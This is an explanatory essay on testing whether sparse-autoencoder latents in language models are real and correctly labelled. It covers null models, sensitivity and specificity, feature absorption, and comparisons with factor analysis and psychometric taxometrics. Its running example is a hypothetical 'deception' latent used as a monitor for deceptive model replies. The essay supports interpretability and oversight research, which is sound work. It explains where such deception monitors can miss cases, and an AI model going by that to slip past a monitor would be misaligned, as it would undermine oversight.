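An SAE built with 16,384 latents will return that many whatever activations researchers train it on, and a labelling model will label every one that activates. A latent labeled "deception" is therefore no evidence that the model has a deception feature. Finding the latent again with another seed doesn't prove the feature is real, because the same procedure may produce the same artifact every time. To find out what the method contributes, researchers have to apply it where the feature can't exist. Psychologists learned to run this check on factor analysis, an older method of looking for hidden variables.

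### Factors in pure noise

Factor analysis summarizes the correlations among many measurements, such as scores on different tests, with a smaller number of variables called factors. In the simplest version, every test is scaled to have a variance of 1, and a factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. The eigenvalues for 50 tests therefore add up to 50. A common rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor accounts for more variance than a single test does.

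Suppose 200 people take 50 tests that have nothing to do with one another. With an unlimited number of people, every correlation would be zero and every eigenvalue exactly 1. With 200 people, chance correlations of around 0.07 remain, and the analysis gathers them into factors. For *p* unrelated tests and *n* people, the largest eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(p/n))² = (1 + √(50/200))² = 2.25

By the same theory, about 22 of the 50 eigenvalues are above 1, so applying the common rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 would produce about 22 factors from pure noise.

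Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed cut-off with a comparison to random data. The researcher generates random data for the same number of people and tests, computes the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. The researcher then keeps a real factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data typically gives for a factor of the same rank. In this example, random data gives about 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9 for the three largest eigenvalues. If the real tests gave hypothetical values of 6.1, 2.6 and 1.8, the researcher would keep the first two factors and drop the third, which is well above 1 but below 1.9.

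A factor that passes shows that the tests are related, but not why. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson described how a general factor could arise without a general ability. Suppose each of ten tests draws on a random half of a large pool of independent abilities. Any two tests then share about half their abilities and correlate at about 0.5. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is about 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, more than half the total of 10. Parallel analysis would rightly keep this factor, because the correlations are real, but no single ability causes them.

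### Gould's charge and the psychometricians' reply

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general factor, which he called *g*. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that Spearman and his successor Cyril Burt had reified *g* by mistaking a summary of correlations for a thing in the head and then using it to explain the correlations.

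Gould's first main argument was that a strong first factor follows from positive correlations among the tests, which good schooling could produce as easily as inherited ability could. His second was that the factors depend on the choice of axes. Louis Thurstone rotated the axes so that each test depended on as few factors as possible, which replaced *g* with several separate abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability. The solutions with and without *g* fit the same correlations equally well.

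Psychometricians, among them Arthur Jensen and John Carroll, replied that the mathematics doesn't force correlations between tests to be positive, so the fact that they nearly always are is a discovery. Thurstone's separate abilities also correlate with one another, and a factor analysis of those correlations also yields a general factor. This factor is stable across different sets of tests. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three batteries that the same 436 adults had taken, and the general factors correlated at 0.99 or more. The general factor, *g*, also predicts results at school and work. Jensen answered the charge of reification by saying that every science uses constructs that nobody can observe directly.

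The reply defends *g* well as a stable cluster with predictive value, but it doesn't show that *g* is one cause, since Thomson's pool of abilities would produce the same stability. Gould was right to criticize the inference from factor to cause but wrong to suggest that little of interest remains without it.

The argument about axes also applies to SAEs. Thurstone's rule for choosing axes is close to the sparsity penalty, since both favor descriptions with few nonzero entries. The directions either method finds are only as trustworthy as the assumption that the real structure is sparse.

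### The same charge against SAEs

*Reify This* (2026), an essay in The Ideas Letter by Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht, applies Gould's criticism to interpretability research. It describes an SAE as a modern, computationally intensive form of factor analysis and identifies two reifications in its use. Researchers first treat recurring patterns in the activations as concepts, and then have a language model name them, whereas twentieth-century psychometricians had to interpret their factors themselves. The essay's examples of poor labels include "numeric values and related words" for the phrase "Homer takes us on an epic journey".

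The criticism of labelling is sound, but the essay gives no rate of failure. It says that each clean example comes with hundreds or thousands of senseless ones, and illustrates this with three bad labels. Chosen examples, good or bad, can't show how common failures are. The essay also points out that one could extract a component from data on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers, but parallel analysis would reject that component if the measurements were unrelated. The useful question is whether latents from a real model do better than latents from a comparable source of noise.

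Unlike Spearman, interpretability researchers can also raise the supposed cause and see what happens. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers increased the activation of a latent that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude said it was the bridge. A latent that only summarized correlations in the text would have no such effect. The essay discusses the experiment but doesn't give it enough weight.

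A direction's effect doesn't confirm its label, since a direction that makes a model write lies might represent secrecy rather than lying. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly distinguishes the contexts in which a latent is active from what its direction causes. Interventions, like labels, need to be compared with noise.

### Scrambling the model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions, because the scanner had taken so many measurements that some fitted by chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes these errors. The paper's harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than those the same method gives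 on a network with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK dictionaries on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
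- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding.

For each dictionary, a language model labeled 100 latents. It then received passages with some tokens marked and judged from the label whether the marks showed where the latent was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and scrambled versions' scores was wider in small models.

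A scrambled model can produce latents with accurate labels because random weights don't destroy the identity of words. Suppose an activation *x* is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Multiplying it by a table of random weights *W* gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still recover them. The nonlinear steps in a real network complicate this, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these steps preserve sparse structure and may even increase it. The untrained model had latents that are easy to label, such as one active on the word "trainers" and another active on "papers".

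Critics on an online forum made this point soon after the first version of the paper appeared. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter noted that all three of the paper's sample latents from a randomized model responded to single tokens, and blamed the scoring rather than SAEs. A participant in the thread also recalled that Bricken and colleagues had tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023, and had found many single-token latents but could make little sense of the others.

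Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, and the results support the critics. Entropy is 0 bits if the latent is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the scrambled models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average label score doesn't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

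In the running example, a scrambled model could produce a latent that is active only on the word "lied". It probably could not produce one that is active on both the spy's false name and the salesman's false assurance but inactive on similar passages without a lie.

### Randomizing the dictionary

Scrambling the model tests whether the latent depends on anything the model learned, but not whether the SAE's training matters. Activations from a trained model contain so much information that even an arbitrary dictionary may pick up some of it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the trained model intact and randomizes parts of the SAE.

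In their frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent is active are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can change the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and BatchTopK, a version of TopK that shares a fixed number of active latents across many inputs.

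| Score | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Labels for the soft-frozen latents predicted activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained latents. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents above 70%.

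Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, and each row of the table needs to be interpreted separately. Guessing scores 0.50 on concept detection, so the trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the frozen decoder is 0.19 above. Random directions therefore achieve most of the trained SAE's margin over chance. Among tens of thousands of latents, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

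The editing test measures, for example, whether swapping some latents can make the model output Japan as Paris's country while still outputting French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it leaves everything else alone but never changes the target. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05. In the other two layers tested, even trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so similar scores in those layers are weak evidence about either kind of dictionary.

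The soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE at editing, but it is not a very random baseline. If a true feature's direction *f* is at right angles to a latent's starting direction *r*, the latent can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* and still keep the required cosine of 0.8 with *r*. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, far higher than expected by chance. A stricter version required a cosine of 0.95 with the starting direction, which limits the cosine with such a feature to 0.31. It still scored 0.68 at editing, so movement toward true features explains only part of the result.

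Nobody seems to have published a full reply, but the paper's own significance tests provide part of an answer. In those tests, trained SAEs beat the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds each, the tests could easily miss small differences. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports only that criticism.

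Comparison with a random dictionary can also narrow what a finding supports. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model changed which latents were active together. They could also detect the change with a random dictionary, so the finding about fine-tuning stands, but it isn't evidence that the trained latents are valid.

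### Structure that a dictionary can't recover

A latent can pass comparisons with both kinds of null model and still be partly an artifact. The merged "deceptive secrecy" latent would appear only in a trained model, since a scrambled one has no features of deception and secrecy to merge, and a random direction would track the combination poorly. These comparisons identify only latents that need no learned structure, so they miss latents that distort what the model has learned.

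Such distortion depends on the design of the SAE. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what several designs assume about concepts. A ReLU latent depends on a single weighted sum, so the region where it is active has a flat boundary, and it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. If a concept is present only when some quantity lies between 1 and 2, a latent with a threshold at 1 will also be active at 5. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, has the same limitation. TopK allows more flexible regions but assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

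Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points representing concepts. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 when the latent is active on all of a concept's cases and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for a concept with a flat boundary, but no more than about 0.5 for a concept without one. In another test, the concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK rebuilt a concept well only when the number of active latents exceeded the concept's dimensions, so no single number of active latents suited all the concepts.

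Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, activates latents according to their distance from the input. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first test, but clusters of points suit a distance-based method, and they don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. SpaDE also did well on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and on an image model, which is better evidence that the assumptions matter in practice.

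Similar designs can also give very different results. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3, although it reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%. If a "deception" latent is missing, the choice of design may therefore be the only reason.

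### Running the comparison

No single null model is correct. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a neuroscience paper, explains that the properties a null model preserves from the real data define the hypothesis it tests. Four comparisons are worth considering for the "deception" latent.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it tests |
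|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights, trained embeddings | Text, architecture, word embeddings | The words alone produce the latent |
| Frozen decoder | Trained model, learned activation rules | Random directions would do as well |
| Frozen encoder | Trained model, learned directions | Random activation rules would do as well |
| Model before chat training | Everything learned from ordinary text | The feature didn't come from chat training |

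A comparison with the original model is necessary only for a claim about what chat training added. Chen and colleagues found that a small share of latents accounted for much of the joint activity in their model after reinforcement learning, and that the original model had the same pattern. Without the comparison, readers could have mistaken the pattern for an effect of that training.

The procedure has five steps.

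1. Choose the score and the margin before training any null. For a claim about the label, the score should be how well the latent separates deception from near misses such as honest mistakes. An average over the dictionary won't do, because single-token latents raise it.
2. Train the null dictionaries with the same text, size and settings as the real one, changing the seed each time.
3. Search every dictionary, real and null, for its best "deception" latent, using one set of passages.
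4. Score the chosen latents on passages that played no part in the search or the labelling.
5. Compare the real latent with the best one from each null dictionary, not with an average null latent.

The last step is necessary because the real latent is itself the highest-scoring of thousands. If 16,384 latents each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 819 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the usual ways of validating latents don't account for this problem. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* addresses it by comparing the highest real score with the highest score from each random relabelling of the data.

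The number of null runs limits how strong the result can be. If the real dictionary were no different from *k* null ones, it would still come first with probability 1/(k + 1). Beating 19 nulls of one kind corresponds to the usual 5% level, while beating three corresponds only to 25%. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each dictionary, so 19 would take nine or ten days.

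Even a 5% significance level is weak if researchers apply it many times. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) looked for SAE latents related to habits that researchers had trained into small models, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of noise. One of twelve models passed, with a score of 0.062 against a threshold of 0.057. If the twelve tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance about 46% of the time.

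The size of the difference matters as well. The formula for kappa works here if the best null score takes the place of chance agreement:

gain = (real score − null score) / (1 − null score)

For the label scores of 0.90 and 0.88, the gain is 0.02 / 0.12, or 0.17. If the baseline were guessing, the same 0.90 would give a gain of 0.80. In a made-up example, if the "deception" latent scored 0.91 on near misses and the best null latent scored 0.66, the gain would be 0.74, and the claim would have real support. No published threshold exists, but a gain below about 0.2 means that the null reproduces most of the impressive-looking result.

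The scrambled model can't be used to test claims about a latent's effect on the output, because it produces nonsense with or without the latent. Testing them requires a comparison with frozen dictionaries on the trained model, using edits of the same size.

Researchers can also use a failure to revise the claim. If the scrambled model does as well, the latent probably tracks particular words, and "forms of the verb *lie*" may be a better label. If only the frozen decoder does as well, the layer contains information about deception, but researchers have no reason to prefer the learned direction to a random one.

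## Testing a feature's label and its boundaries

A latent that outperforms its null models depends on something the model learned, but its label may still be wrong. To label a latent "deception" is to predict that it will be active on text in which someone deceives someone else, and inactive on other text. Doctors make the same kind of prediction about a blood test, and the measures they use to check it also work for latents.

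### The label as a diagnostic test

Sensitivity is the share of deceptive texts that activate the latent. Specificity is the share of non-deceptive texts that do not activate it. Positive predictive value is the share of activating texts that are deceptive, and it depends on how common deception is as well as on the latent.

Suppose the "deception" latent has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and one text in 10,000 is deceptive (all made-up figures). A million texts would then divide like this:

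| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Latent inactive | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

The predictive value is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%. Someone who reads every text that activates the latent will read about 111 honest texts for each deceptive one. On a test set that is half deceptive, the same latent would have a predictive value of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%. A predictive value therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how common deception was in the test set.

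A low predictive value doesn't refute the label, because activation can still be strong evidence of a rare event. Here, it multiplies the odds that a text is deceptive by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. For comparison, the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied multiplies the odds of Arabic by about 3,300.

The 9,999 false alarms are also good evidence about what the latent responds to. If most of them come from crime novels, "crime fiction" may be the better label. If they have nothing in common, the label may be right but the latent imprecise.

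A latent's specificity also depends on whether it is measured per token or per text. If a latent is wrongly active on one honest token in 10,000, and the errors are independent, it will be wrongly active at least once in about 5% of honest texts that are 500 tokens long.

### Labels that are too broad

To measure sensitivity, a researcher needs deceptive texts found without using the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a shortcut that uses no label. A language model reads fifteen passages that activate a latent and writes ten new ones like them. The score is the share of new passages that activate the latent.

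The test covered 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 whose labels predicted activity well, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the failures were not due to the language model writing poor passages. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from about 0.93 with 65,000 latents to about 0.86 with a million.

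Most latents did well, but this score can be high even when the label is far too broad. If the "deception" latent is active only on spoken lies, all fifteen examples and the new passages will contain spoken lies, so the latent could score 1.0 even if it is never active on forged documents. The study also excluded latents that had too few examples or stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Together these made up 79% of the largest dictionaries, and they could easily include a latent for something as rare as deception.

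An accurate label can also apply to more than one latent. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents that human experts had labeled and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". On average, knowing the label still left about seven latents to choose from.

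These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary dictionary. The latents came from two models and many layers, so some shared labels may mark one feature that a model passes from layer to layer. The collection also has an unusual number of latents for singular and plural. But the criticism of the usual scoring method is sound. The method tests whether a label predicts when one latent is active, so it gives "plural nouns" a high score for each of the 101 latents that share the label.

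McCann proposes a harder test but has not run it on any latents. For the "deception" latent, a researcher would first find its neighbors, the eight latents whose activity overlaps most with it, perhaps including ones for secrecy and crime fiction. She would then collect pairs of passages, one that activates only the "deception" latent and one that activates only a neighbor. A judge who knows only the label picks the passage that fits it better. A score near 0.5 means that the label describes the neighbors equally well, so the researcher needs a narrower one.

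Researchers can also test whether a latent's passages belong together before anyone tries to explain why. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), judges see five passages, four of which activate the latent, and pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents and were right 64% of the time on average. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. The latents ranked similarly when the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the judge, with a correlation of 0.83.

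If a latent scores low on this test, there is no need to write a label for it. A high score is not enough to settle the label, because the odd passage is one that happened to activate some other latent. If that passage is about cooking, the judge will pick it out whether the other four have deception in common or only crime.

### Building near misses

A near miss is a text that resembles a deceptive one in everything except the deceit. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a label as strong only if it includes such cases. One can build them systematically by starting from a definition of deception and removing one part at a time. For example, deceiving people could be defined as trying to make them believe something that one believes to be false.

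| Removed from the definition | Deceptive text | Near miss | Rival label it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's disbelief (honest error) | A guard knows the train has left and says it is still there | A guard thinks the train is still there and says so, but it has left | "False statements" |
| The wish to be believed (sarcasm) | In pouring rain, Ana phones a friend and says the weather is lovely, so that he will visit | In pouring rain, Ana says it to the friend who is sharing her umbrella | "Saying the opposite of what is true" |
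| The wish to be believed (fiction) | A man tells a hotel clerk that he is a duke, to get credit | An actor on a stage says that he is a duke | "Pretending" |
| The attempt itself | Asked about his debt, a husband says he has none | A husband doesn't mention his debt, and nobody asks | "Secrets" |

Some people would say that the silent husband is deceiving his wife. Before running the test, the researcher has to decide whether her definition of deception includes silence like his. Otherwise, she can explain away any result.

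The order of information also matters. A language model processes text from left to right, so the latent's activation at "it is still there" can't depend on anything later. If the story reveals only in the next paragraph that the guard knew, the latent should be inactive at the lie.

The test also needs deceptive texts without the usual signs. For example, a man who had his secretary open a letter may truthfully say "I haven't opened it" to mislead someone. If the latent activates on outright lies but not on cases like this, "lying" is a better label than "deception".

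Near misses test what the label means, but they don't measure how often the latent will be wrong in use. If the latent is inactive on all of 100 near misses, its false-alarm rate on such texts could still be as high as 3%. As a rule of thumb, *n* cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one honest text in 10,000 activates the latent, someone would have to draw about 30,000 honest texts at random from the material where they plan to use it and find no false alarms.

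### Why a latent can miss obvious cases

A latent may do well on near misses and still be inactive on texts that plainly fit its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced many of these gaps to the sparsity penalty. In *A is for Absorption*, they studied pairs of concepts in which one, the child, never occurs without the other, the parent. For example, the child could be the word "short" and the parent any word that starts with S.

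Let *p* be the direction for the parent and *c* the direction for the child, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is *p* when only the parent is present and *p* + *c* when both are. Two dictionaries can rebuild these activations perfectly:

| What is present | Active latents with {*p*, *c*} | Active latents with {*p*, *p* + *c*} |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | *p* | *p* |
| Parent and child | *p* and *c* | *p* + *c* |

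The dictionary on the left matches the concepts, but it needs two active latents when the child is present, at a strength of 1 each. The one on the right needs only one. Its direction has to have length 1 like the others, so its strength is √2, or 1.41. If the child is present in 5% of texts and the parent without the child in another 20%, the average sum of strengths is

{*p*, *c*}: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

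{*p*, *p* + *c*}: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the loss is lower for the dictionary on the right. That dictionary works only if the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. Encoder weights of *p* − *c* can achieve this, since their dot product is 1 with *p* but 0 with *p* + *c*. The parent latent then means "starts with S, except for *short*", an effect called feature absorption.

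Training can reach this solution gradually. If the second latent has taken in a share δ of the parent's direction, the strengths on a text with both concepts add up to

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this in which the directions could have any length. When they trained SAEs on artificial data with these frequencies, absorption appeared. When the same features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Some absorption remained even when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time.

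"A is for Absorption" describes a latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. This effect disappeared if the "starts with S" component was first taken out of the "short" latent, so that latent carried the first-letter information and the model was still using it. This problem, called absorption, occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

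Deception has many specific forms that could have their own latents. For example, a phishing email, which poses as a message from a bank or an employer to obtain a password, is always deceptive. If the dictionary has a latent for phishing, the "deception" latent may be inactive on those emails. The generated-passage test could miss this because the fifteen examples would never include passages about phishing.

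The next step after finding a gap like this is to check which latents are active on the missed texts, and whether their directions have a component along the "deception" direction. If the directions do share that component, the dictionary has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, but the model may still represent deception as one thing. Until someone has checked, an inactive "deception" latent is poor evidence that a text, or a model's reply, is honest.

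### No single right dictionary

Larger dictionaries also divide a concept among several latents, which is called feature splitting. In one of the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues examined, one latent was active on words starting with a lowercase l and another on words starting with a capital L. Splitting does less harm than absorption because the latents together still cover the whole concept, so anyone who wants "starts with L" can use both. Researchers can detect splitting by adding latents to a simple classifier one at a time and measuring how much each improves it. The second latent clearly improved the classifier for L but made almost no difference for N.

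Feature splitting raises the question of which dictionary has the right units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that the sets SAEs find are neither complete nor atomic.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving latents into it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and adding the latent counts it twice. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, reports an early version of this test on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the 657 latents in the larger dictionary whose cosine similarity with every latent in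 the smaller one was at most 0.7, 628 improved the reconstruction. One of these was active on "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent.

So small dictionaries do miss some features. The division is less clear for latents above the 0.7 threshold, because about a third of them also improved the reconstruction. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper used 0.4 for Gemma.

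Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they have room for latents that combine concepts, such as "deceptive secrecy". If a model represents three colors and three shapes, an SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", instead of separate latents for colors and shapes. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

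This is good evidence that many latents share parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the model's real units. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another remained unexplained. Its own sparsity constraint may also introduce combinations or gaps. Even if a direction can be written as a sum of parts, the model may not use those parts separately. It might well use Einstein as a single unit, much as people do. The finding also has to fit with the evidence that many latents persist across dictionary sizes.

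No dictionary size is inherently the right one, so a researcher can choose where to draw a feature's boundaries to suit her purpose. If she needs a monitor that catches false assurances to users, she should try several sizes and keep the one whose latents best separate those assurances. She can't cite that choice as evidence that the model divides deception in the same way.

### Whether there is a category at all

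Sensitivity and specificity assume that every text is either deceptive or not. If deceit comes in degrees, the researcher partly chooses where to draw the line between the two groups. Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to test for this problem in psychology. They look for a taxon, a group whose boundary exists whether or not anyone has drawn it.

The general procedure, as *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* describes it, is to sort people by one sign of a condition and see how the other signs behave along the way. In the method called MAXCOV, the researcher divides the sorted people into windows and computes the covariance of two other signs within each. Suppose that there really are two groups, and that the two signs are unrelated within each group. In a window where a share *q* of people belong to the taxon, the covariance is

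q × (1 − q) × D₁ × D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the groups' averages on the two signs. If both differences are 2, the covariance is 0.36 when 10% of the window belongs to the taxon, 1.00 when half does, and 0.36 again when 90% does. The curve has a peak where the groups mix. If there is only a continuum, the covariance tends to stay about the same in every window, and there is no clear peak.

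Real curves are rarely this clean, so researchers compare them with curves from simulated categorical and continuous data. A common index for this comparison runs from 0 for a continuum to 1 for a category. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, a study of traits such as lack of guilt, reported a value of about 0.32, which counts as support for a continuum.

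Most mental disorders that researchers have tested look like continua. An earlier review left addictions, autism and schizotypy (a disposition toward schizophrenia-like traits) as possible exceptions. Meehl thought schizotypy was a category and the foundation of true schizophrenia (Mason, 2014, *The Duality of Schizotypy*), while Hans Eysenck and others thought it was a dimension.

Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, show why it is hard to settle whether autism is a category or a continuum. They reviewed 14 studies of conditions that begin in childhood. The evidence on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language impairment mostly favored continua, whereas most of the autism studies reported a category. But many of the autism studies had combined patients from clinics with people recruited elsewhere, which leaves out much of the middle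 of the range. In simulations, combining samples this way made data with no categories appear to have one.

Researchers can make the same mistake with a latent. If the test set contains only blatant lies and bland weather reports, any measure of deceit will show two separate groups, because the set leaves out everything in between. A taxometric test of "deception" would need an ordinary sample of text, including thousands of evasive and half-true passages. It would also need several separate signs of deception, such as people's ratings of how false a statement is and how much the speaker wants others to believe it.

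The latent's own activation is a poor choice of sign because it is zero on nearly all text, and Toffalini and colleagues warn that very skewed measures can also look like categories. The dot product of the model's activation with the latent's direction, taken before the encoder sets anything to zero, would be safer. Clustering the texts wouldn't help, because clustering methods return groups even when there are none.

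Paulo and Belrose changed their odd-one-out task so that all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If latents only marked whether something was present, strongly and weakly activating passages would look alike, and the language model judging them would be right 20% of the time. With four strong passages and one weak one, it was right 51% of the time, so most latents aren't on-off markers of one concept. They don't behave like consistent scales either, because the model did worse than chance with four weak passages and one strong one.

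### When categories overlap

Comorbidity is another sign that a boundary may be in the wrong place. If 10% of people have one disorder and 10% have another, 1% should have both by chance. If 6% do (made-up figures), something connects them. One disorder may cause the other, or both may have a common cause. The two sets of criteria may also share symptoms, as those for depression and generalized anxiety disorder share poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating. Or the manual may have split one condition into two. Toffalini and colleagues cite comorbidity as one reason to think of these conditions as overlapping dimensions, as systems such as HiTOP do.

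Low comorbidity can also mislead. DSM-III excluded a diagnosis of panic disorder when the attacks were due to major depression, so many people with both problems received only one diagnosis. The 1987 revision dropped that exclusion. Feature absorption may similarly keep the "deception" and "phishing" latents from ever being active together, even though phishing always involves deception.

When two latents are often active together, the near-miss pairs can help explain why. If "deception" and "secrecy" are both active on open lies and on kept secrets, they may be two pieces of one broader feature, or both labels may be too narrow. If "deception" is active only on the lies and "secrecy" only on the secrets, their overlap in ordinary text probably reflects how people write about lies.

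### Concepts that lie on curves

Latents that are never active together can also be parts of one structure. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. A latent pointing at Wednesday has a dot product of 1 with Wednesday, 0.62 with Tuesday and Thursday, and less than 0 with the other days. With a threshold of 0.7 it is active only on Wednesday, but with a threshold of 0.5 it is active on Tuesday through Thursday. The number of categories depends on the threshold, even though the circle stays the same.

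Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent in their smallest GPT-2 dictionary. Their dictionary with 49,152 latents had a separate latent for each day, as well as latents for several days at once.

A curved shape like this, with few dimensions of its own inside a much larger space, is called a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for days, ages, colors and temperatures in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually from one point to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

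They describe three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. A few latents can act as coordinates for the whole shape, or many latents can each cover a separate piece. The third way, which they call dilution, is a mixture in which many latents cover overlapping pieces and no small group accounts for the whole. They found dilution in Llama with five designs of SAE. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company where most of the team works, gives temperature as an example. One latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and another for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model has a scale for temperature.

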